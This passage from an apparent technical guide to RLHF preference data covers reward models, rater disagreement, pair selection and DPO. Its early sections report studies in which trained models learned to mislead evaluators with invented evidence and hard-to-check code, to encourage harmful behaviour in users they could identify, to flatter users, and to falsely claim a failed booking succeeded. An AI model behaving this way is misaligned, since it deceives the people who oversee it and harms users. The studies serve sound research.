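Training on such judgements can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on judgements from people who had unlimited time to assess similar arguments.

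A second 7B model wrote programs. Its reward came from an automatic check of whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, rather than from a learned model. The researchers chose this check to imitate how people had tested programs in a pilot.

Paid evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

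| Training reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from untimed judgements | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests (automatic) | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the tests evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

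The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too much to read in three minutes, so the question-answering results come from rushed evaluators. But the effect still occurred when the training labels were collected without a time limit.

### Approval from users

Thumbs-up clicks come from people who wanted the answer. The drawback is that the model often has information about the person who will click.

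In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a method that learns from single judgements instead of pairs. In one setting, users asked a therapist-like chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. When only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the model still encouraged those users, whom it could recognise from their background descriptions, and gave everyone else sound advice. This model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

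Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In a flight-booking task, though, the model trained without filtering learned to lie to users by saying that a failed booking had succeeded, and the model trained with filtering learned to talk users out of booking.

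We cannot tell from the experiment how many real people would reward harmful advice, but its result means that a low number would not be very reassuring. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about them. That protection weakens when raters hold the conversation themselves. Lambert lists a related open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since they may reward answers that agree with them. Separating the two roles makes long conversations hard to collect, because they have to continue in real time.

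*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on users' "Love" reactions to its Meta AI chatbot and combined with separate models for helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, reports that predicted thumbs-ups correlated well with the ordinary reward model, but Meta judged them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning after a failed experiment. Users tended to approve the final answer rather than the clarifying questions before it, which favoured long replies. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodbyes, which favoured flattery. The same fault led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Meta kept predicted thumbs-ups as one of several scores for ranking sampled answers.

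### AI judges as labellers

Bansal and colleagues paid about 17 cents for each human judgement and 1.3 cents for each GPT-3.5 comparison, even though they ran each one twice, once in each order. The judgements looked similar in quality. One person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5's agreed 60.5%.

This evidence for AI labels is weaker than it seems. The scoring gave half a point whenever only one of the two labels was "equal", so a judge that called every pair equal would have scored about 65%. GPT-3.5's prompt did not offer a tie as an option. Instead, its verdict counted as a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed it, which happened on 47% of pairs. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but swapping the order is still a simple test of any judge.

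Open recipes have relied on AI labels with good results. In the Tülu 2 experiments, GPT-4's labels gave better results than the public human datasets. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. It is unknown how leading developers divide labelling between people and AI judges.

Errors are harder to average out with an AI judge than with a group of people, because a second query to the same model will mostly reproduce its biases, while a second person may notice what the first one missed. Human labels are therefore most useful on a sample of the pairs the AI judge has labelled, especially those where its label changes with the order in which the responses are shown.

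### Averaging raters who disagree for good reasons

A 6–4 vote can come from ten people who are unsure or from two groups with firm and opposite views. In the second case, better guidelines will not produce a consensus, and the question is whether one averaged score should represent both groups.

Pooling everyone's votes under the Bradley-Terry model amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its total wins over the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so pooling favours red, although three of the five people like blue best.

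Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training would change the winner. Blue beats both red and green by 3 votes to 2, so a reward model trained on majority labels would rank blue highest. Soft labels can overrule the majority because they keep the minority's votes, which majority labels discard.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the Borda result as a known defect that RLHF inherits. But the result has a reasonable defence, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. If a model has to give everyone the same answer, wide acceptability may be worth more than a narrow majority. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds a partial guarantee that, if each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, the best option's average benefit can exceed the Borda winner's only by a limited factor. That factor grows roughly with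 the square of how decisively people choose, so the guarantee is weakest when people have strong preferences.

Others reject the single score itself. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the score to an old and contested assumption that any preference can be measured. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement may reflect several valid readings of a question, and that pooling judgements determines which reading the model learns. Proposed alternatives include personalised rewards and training to benefit the worst-served group.

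Ghafouri and colleagues think both sides overlook that some labels express no preference at all. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In an analysis of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts are large, but they do not show which verdicts were right. If the inconsistent raters share a background or outlook, removing them also removes that point of view from the data.

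Whichever side a team takes, it should store every vote with an anonymous rater number. The team can then compute a majority later if it needs one, whereas storing only the majority would lose the individual votes.

### Checks during collection

Problems are easiest to fix while batches are still arriving. The simplest check is to show raters some of their earlier pairs again after a few days. Under the assumptions above, 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20%, and 90% agreement implies about 5%. With only 75 repeats, the agreement figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so it is weak evidence about any single rater. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest rewording questions and randomising the order of answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends regular calibration tasks and audits, because raters' standards drift.

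Agreement between raters should be broken down by topic and corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, ratings and comparisons would have matched on about 33% of pairs by chance, so the observed 40.6% gives a kappa of only 0.11. Hosking and colleagues, using a similar measure, found agreement of 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. Low agreement on facts calls for giving raters more time or using experts. On political questions, raters may genuinely disagree, so the split in their votes should be preserved.

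One way to check for length bias is to count how often the longer answer wins. A rate well above half doesn't prove bias, because longer answers can contain more information, so it is more useful to inspect pairs where the extra text adds nothing. Bansal and colleagues found no length effect in their human comparisons, where preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. But they had capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding. In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

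A team can test whether its labels reward agreement with the user by including prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief. Each prompt gets two answers, one that corrects the belief and one that goes along with it. The prompt's writer and someone else both judge the pair. If the writer picks the agreeable answer more often than the other judge does, the labels are rewarding agreement, and people other than the writer should do the judging.

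## Choosing which prompts and answers to compare

Labelling a pair of answers costs about the same whether or not the model learns anything from it, while extra answers are cheap to sample. A team can therefore get more from the same labelling budget by carefully choosing which pairs raters compare.

### Prompts and the models that answer them

Prompts usually come from raters or from users. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote each prompt and then chose between two answers. Meta preferred this task to more elaborate ones because it allowed a wider range of prompts. Meta instructed annotators working on safety to write adversarial prompts.

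User traffic is closer to real use but repetitive. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta selected prompts from the traffic of its character chatbots. Meta filtered the prompts for privacy and safety, discarded those that were close in meaning to others, then sampled the rest to meet quotas for language, difficulty and what the user wanted. The quotas also required at least 10% of prompts to be the first turn of a conversation and allowed no character to supply more than 3%. Without such limits, the model mostly learns the preferences that apply to its most common requests.

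If both answers come from one model at one setting, they may differ too little to be worth comparing. For Llama 2, Meta sampled the answers from two variants of the model at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Answers drawn from many models differ more, but they also differ more in length and formatting, in ways unrelated to quality. CharacterFlywheel therefore filtered its pairs by differences in length and number of emojis.

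### What a label can teach

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the better answer wins with probability $p$, one label gives $p(1-p)$ units of information about the gap in scores. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, so reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 labels when the two scores are equal and 89 when the gap is 3.

However, measuring a gap accurately does not necessarily improve the policy. When DPO starts, the policy equals the reference, and every label pushes equally hard towards the answer it favours. The average push towards the better answer is therefore proportional to $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the probability that a label favours that answer, so the labels on a tied pair cancel out on average.

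| Gap in score | Chance that the better answer wins | Information per label | Information if 20% of labels are reversed | Average first push in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.060 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.45 |

Comparing nearly tied answers gives the most information about their scores, while comparing answers with a large score gap changes the policy the most. If raters reverse 20% of labels at every gap, a tie keeps 36% of its information and a gap of 3 keeps only 9%. In practice, large gaps lose less than this because raters make fewer mistakes on them. If raters reverse 20% of labels at a tie but only 2% at a gap of 3, the tie gives about 3 times as much information, compared with 5.5 times when there are no errors.

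The Llama 2 annotators agreed with one another more often when the two answers differed more clearly. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted their choices 80.7% of the time when they called one answer "significantly better", but 54.7% of the time when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

### Choosing pairs by what is still unknown

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for labeling near ties in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed pool using as few labels as possible. Many earlier methods request labels wherever the estimated gap between two answers is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun instead request them where the plausible range for the gap includes zero. For example, they would label a pair whose gap is between −0.3 and 0.5 rather than one whose gap is between 1 and 5, because the second pair's winner is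 already clear even though its gap is measured less precisely.

They prove that the main term in the number of labels their method needs is within a constant factor of the best possible. In their tests on real and synthetic preferences, it needed fewer labels than existing methods. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that no pair is exactly tied, and that the gap is a linear function of known features of the answers. If raters are careless on hard pairs, the method will collect many of its labels on the pairs where they are least reliable.

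Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, aim directly at the quality of the trained policy. They propose sampling many answers to each prompt and choosing the pairs to label before any feedback arrives. For DPO, they prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big),$$

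where $I$ measures how sensitive the policy is to each direction in which its parameters could change, $\Sigma$ measures how well the chosen pairs cover those directions, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The shortfall is large if the policy is sensitive to some kind of difference that the pairs hardly cover. Comparing two paraphrases of one answer therefore adds almost nothing. The ideal choice depends on the unknown best policy, so the method uses the reference policy as a stand-in, which works if the two are close.

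In simulations with 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, this design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with one earlier method and by 58–61% compared with another. Han and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons of film reviews, where their pairs gave higher reward than arbitrary pairs at the same KL divergence. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, selected with their method. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model's answers beat the preferred answers in Anthropic's data more often than did those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

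These language models are small and old, and arbitrary pairs are a weak baseline. The theory also assumes that the best policy lies within the class being trained and that its scores are bounded and smooth. Liu and colleagues caution that methods of this kind often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

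An older approach trains several reward models and requests labels where their predictions disagree most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) notes that this worsened performance on some tasks in the original RLHF work. The paper instead estimates uncertainty from a reward model's last layer and looks for opposing answers that are both strong and uncertain. It tests this method on a language model of only 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

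### Best of N

Many teams choose pairs for their contrast instead. They sample N answers, find the best, and pair it with the worst or with a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the sampling model's answers that score no higher than $y$. In their simplified case, the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same model. If each individual answer is also rare, the learned gap between $y$ and $y'$ is approximately

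$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

For answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles, the reward gap is 0.69 when N is 2 and 4.85 when N is 8. The reward scale therefore depends on how the team built the pairs as well as on what people prefer, so beta may need to be larger when N is larger.

With few pairs, wide gaps between answers are easier to learn from, but a large N leaves out most of the possible comparisons. In the limit, the data compares only the best and worst answers, so the reward model learns little about those in between. In a synthetic experiment, a larger N worked better with few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upwards N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

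On real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same reward-model accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The advantage of the larger N shrank with a large amount of data but did not reverse. Best-against-worst pairs beat best-against-random pairs when data were scarce and performed similarly when data were plentiful.

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a large N suits teams that are short of labels. They estimate that finding the best of N answers takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such pairs would need 30,720 human judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. A large N therefore saves human labelling only if raters can pick out the best answer at a glance or a cheap model does most of the sorting.

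The choice of sampling model matters too. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring answers to the pool improved the reward model's accuracy, and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. On grade-school maths, extra high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, probably because they displaced the plausible mistakes that the reward model has to detect.

These experiments used another reward model as a perfectly consistent labeller and did not train a policy. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained policies on pairs of the best and worst sampled answers, starting from two versions of Llama. As the number of sampled answers grew, one version's win rate fluctuated and the other's fell.

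### The methods side by side

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested these strategies on the same prompts. They drew answers from 30 open models and had an AI judge label the chosen pairs. They then trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from Tülu 3's 8B SFT model. Policy scores are averages over four benchmarks, and reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2.

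| Pairs selected | Answers judged per prompt | Policy gain, points | Reward-model gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Most uncertain | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers predicted to be strong | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Widest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large model against small model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models are treated as noise. By that standard, choosing the pairs an ensemble was most uncertain about was worse than random selection for the policy and no better for the reward model. Pairs of strong answers, which are often near ties, did worse than random pairs on both measures.

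The "widest plausible gap" method estimates a range of scores for each answer and picks the two answers whose scores could differ most. It needs only two judgements per prompt because the ranges come from a reward model, which the researchers update after each batch of labels. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, which suggests that they benefit more from variety. Always preferring a large Qwen model's answer to a small one's worked best for DPO and worst for reward models. The advantage of this rule also fell sharply with two other preference-training algorithms.

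Most of the policy gains are on AlpacaEval 2, where best-against-worst pairs added 28.9 points. The same pairs lowered the IFEval score by 1.6 points. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain is 5.2 points from best-against-worst pairs and 3.6 from random pairs. The method saves labels but not computation, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

These results do not refute Zhao and Jun, whose method aims to predict winners. Measuring exactly how close two equally good answers are does little to improve a policy.

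### Better answers or wider gaps

Improving the preferred answer and worsening the rejected one both widen the gap between them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately, again starting from Tülu 3's 8B SFT model. A reward model sorted the answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the preferred answer raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected answer while always preferring the best one moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. When the preferred answers were kept identical and the gap was widened, the score rose by just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

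*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model. It compares 21 datasets that pair answers from larger and smaller Qwen models. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the preferred answers helped little once they were as good as those of the model being trained. Training the model to prefer a 3B model's answers to a 1.5B model's raised its average from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 achieved with Tülu 3's much more expensive data.

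Both studies found that making the rejected answer worse stops helping once it is clearly worse than the preferred one. Part of their disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues found their largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, while GSM8K scores rose only from 79.3 to 80.4 over the same range of preferred answers. Their weakest preferred answers may also have been worse than what the model could already write, which would lead to poor results according to both studies.

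A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain how a model can surpass its training answers. If preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If beta is 0.1 and an answer is 1.5 times as likely under $\pi_w$ as under $\pi_l$, DPO multiplies the answer's weight by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. DPO can therefore greatly exaggerate a small but consistent difference, whether or not anyone intended that difference.

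In one experiment for *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading. Before training, a team should check whether its preferred answers differ consistently from the rejected ones in length, formatting or tone. Training can also fail when both answers come from stronger models. Preferring a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made an 8B model worse, and both answers in each pair became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected answers that were better than anything the 8B model could write.

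### Why comparisons go out of date

A reward model trained on answers from an early version of the policy learns to recognise that version's mistakes. Once the policy has stopped making them, the reward model has to rank answers of a kind that no rater has compared. DPO has a related problem with off-policy pairs, because changing the probabilities of two answers that the policy would almost never write has little direct effect on what it does write.

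Repeated rounds address this by collecting labels on the latest policy's answers, retraining, and starting again. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) updated the policy and reward model while labels were still arriving. It reports that this was necessary for the best summaries, but by the time the system identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used in training. The paper recommends working in batches instead.

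Meta followed that pattern for Llama 2, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions. It found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on answers from a newer policy, so it collected fresh comparisons before each new round of tuning. It also kept the older and public data, and saw no harm from the public data. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems because it was trained only on the best answers sampled from the second. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this.

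Interconnects counts six preference rounds for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron. It attributes the practice largely to convenience, because vendors deliver labels in batches and several small training runs are less risky than one large one. It also reports that a team at Hugging Face tried and failed to train one model on preference data collected for another, though the contract was small. Rounds have since become routine in at least one large product. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions up to September 2025, and seven of the eight that Meta tested on the public increased engagement. Many things changed between versions, so these results do not isolate the value of fresh labels.

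### Testing fresh pairs against borrowed ones

In a more controlled test, *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, then repeated the process with pairs from a different model, aya-3B, keeping everything else fixed. EuroLLM-9B's own pairs improved results in 10 of 14 settings. The aya-3B pairs improved results by at most 1.7 points and often left them unchanged or slightly worse. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the answers, but the two models' answers may also have differed in quality.

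A small share of on-policy data may be enough. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their off-policy data with pairs that included the policy's own answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% gave no further improvement. When the preferred answers were poor, replacing 10% raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 1.9 points.

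The Qwen results show that pairs from other models can still work well, and on-policy answers don't guarantee a large gain. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model, and the 8B model's average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the pairs' age, which would require comparing pairs from an earlier and a current version of the same policy at equal labelling cost.

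A cheaper response is to keep the old pairs but reweight them. Weighted preference optimisation, which *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes, gives more influence to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. Reweighting adds no judgements about new kinds of answer, so it only postpones the next round of labelling.

To decide when to collect another round of comparisons, a team can label a few hundred pairs from the current policy and measure how often the existing reward model predicts the raters' choices, separately for clear and slight preferences. A drop in accuracy on clear preferences suggests that the reward model is out of date, whereas a drop in overall accuracy may only mean that the policy's answers have become harder to tell apart.

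## Training the reward model

In the usual reward model, as Lambert describes it, a small linear layer called the scalar head takes the language model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs one number. Training adjusts the head and normally the language model too.

### The loss and its gradient

Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. For one pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, this means minimising

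$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, so the gradient with respect to the reward model's weights is

$$\nabla L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)\big].$$

Each step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer being preferred. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4, the predicted preference is 0.69, the loss is 0.37 and the gradient weight is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.17 and the weight 0.69. Mistaken labels therefore have the largest effect where the model is most confident in the correct answer. At a score gap of 3, one reversed label has as much effect as about 20 correct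 ones.

Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the loss never moves the scalar head's bias term from its initial value. The shift can also differ between prompts. A reward model could score every answer to a coding question near 6 and every poem near −2 without increasing the training loss. A filter that kept all answers scoring above 3 would then keep bad code and discard good poems.

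Ranking several answers to a prompt, as in InstructGPT, yields pairs that share answers. Lambert notes that shuffling these pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. Another option is to model the whole ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With two answers, the ranking model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

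### Which model to start from

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of training passes. They tested the models on a benchmark where most tasks involve picking the one good answer out of four. The table shows the best average score for each combination they report, and the maths score of the best model trained on both datasets.

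| Starting model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both | Maths, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 | 67.8 |
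| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 | 69.9 |

In maths, the starting model mattered most. The 7B Qwen model beat both 70B models, consistent with Qwen's strength in the subject. Earlier post-training also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B without post-training reached 64.9 on both datasets, 8 points below Meta's instruction-tuned version of it. Weaknesses also carried over, with the safety score falling from 89.8 with the Tülu SFT model to 86.0 with the DPO model.

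Each figure is the best of several runs, chosen on the benchmark, and two models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so differences of a point or less mean little. The highest-scoring starting model also does not always suit a given policy. The same study found that PPO gained less when the reward model was built on a different line of models than the policy.

### Values that come with the starting model

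The pretrained model that a reward model is built on also influences which answers it scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked about the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual aims, such as freedom and success, and communion covers relationships, such as love and family.

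The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On the "worst thing" prompts the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five about communion and none about agency for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency for the Llama-based models. When the words were categorised with a second dictionary, the Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity, though these differences were less consistent on the negative prompts.

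The ten models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same split before preference training. They found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They also computed an implicit reward from the log ratio of two models' probabilities, as DPO does, and gave more weight to words the models were likely to use. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored as more typical of Llama than "Love" did. The gap generally grew with model size.

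The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. On subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap was smaller with more data. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset the difference, and the choice of dataset had little effect.

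That figure is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained at the largest data size. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. These two were trained with a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too. The controlled runs also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them, and full training might erase more of the starting model's values.

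Christian and colleagues did not train any policies. The formula for the optimal policy implies that a bias in the reward will shift the policy in the same direction, by an amount that depends on beta. It does not show that scores for single words predict scores for whole answers, or that everyday prompts would reveal the difference. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, which is suggestive. Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work that followed policies through RLHF and found that the effect of the base model shrank during training but did not disappear. The direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, each against a different reward model, with both reward models trained on the same preference data but from different starting models.

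This complicates the advice to match the reward model to the policy's family. If both come from Llama, the reference policy and the reward may be biased in the same direction, and only the preference data would counteract that bias.

### Size, data and number of passes

Increasing the reward model's size from 8B to 70B raised its RewardBench 2 score by 3.3 points when it was trained from Llama Instruct and by 4.0 when it was trained from the Tülu SFT model. Whether a larger reward model produces a better policy is less certain. Ivison and colleagues gained only 0.6 points overall from a reward model five times the size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained four policies with PPO against several reward models. Replacing Skywork's 8B reward model with its 27B one raised the policies' averages on 20 benchmarks by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

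The 1.8B and 7B versions of the POLAR reward model performed about equally on preference tests, but policies trained with the 7B version scored 0.6 to 3.6 points higher. POLAR first trains on a task that needs no preference labels. It is given three answers to a prompt, two of them from the same language model, and learns to score that pair above a pair from different models. It then trains briefly on human rankings. During reinforcement learning, it scores each rollout by how well it matches a reference answer.

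One policy's score rose from 56.5 to 59.7 with an ordinary 7B reward model trained on the same rankings. With reference answers added, it reached 60.8, and with the pretraining stage as well, 63.2. However, someone has to supply a good reference answer for every training prompt, and the Skywork models that POLAR outperformed did not need them.

In the table above, training on both the Tülu and Skywork datasets beat training on either alone for every starting model where Malik and colleagues report the comparison. The Tülu mix holds 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and helped most with factuality. Skywork's 80,000 pairs, selected from existing datasets, helped with safety and with staying on topic. Skywork has less than a third as many pairs but, used alone, beat Tülu alone on all five smaller starting models, so the number of pairs cannot fully explain the scores. Taking subsets of the two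 datasets lowered scores.

An average score can exaggerate the benefit of a data mixture. Adding the Tülu data to the Skywork data raised Qwen's score by 8.8 points, but about 60% of that gain came from one of the six domains, which tests whether a model treats equally correct answers alike. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, too, a more varied mixture greatly improved a reward model's benchmark score without improving the policy. A drop in accuracy on one kind of prompt, even when average accuracy holds steady, indicates a poor mixture.

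The usual advice is to pass through the data once, because reward models overfit easily. Malik and colleagues tested one to three passes.

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
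| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tülu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

On Tülu data, a second pass clearly helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. Of the 18 best models, one for each reported combination of starting model and data, eight had trained for two passes. One pass is a sensible default, but a second is worth trying at a low learning rate.

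Overfitting can be easy to miss if a team tracks only accuracy on held-out pairs. The reward model may keep ranking each pair the same way while the gaps between its scores grow, which raises held-out loss but leaves accuracy flat. The larger gaps then affect the policy as a smaller KL coefficient (beta) would.

### Margins and centring

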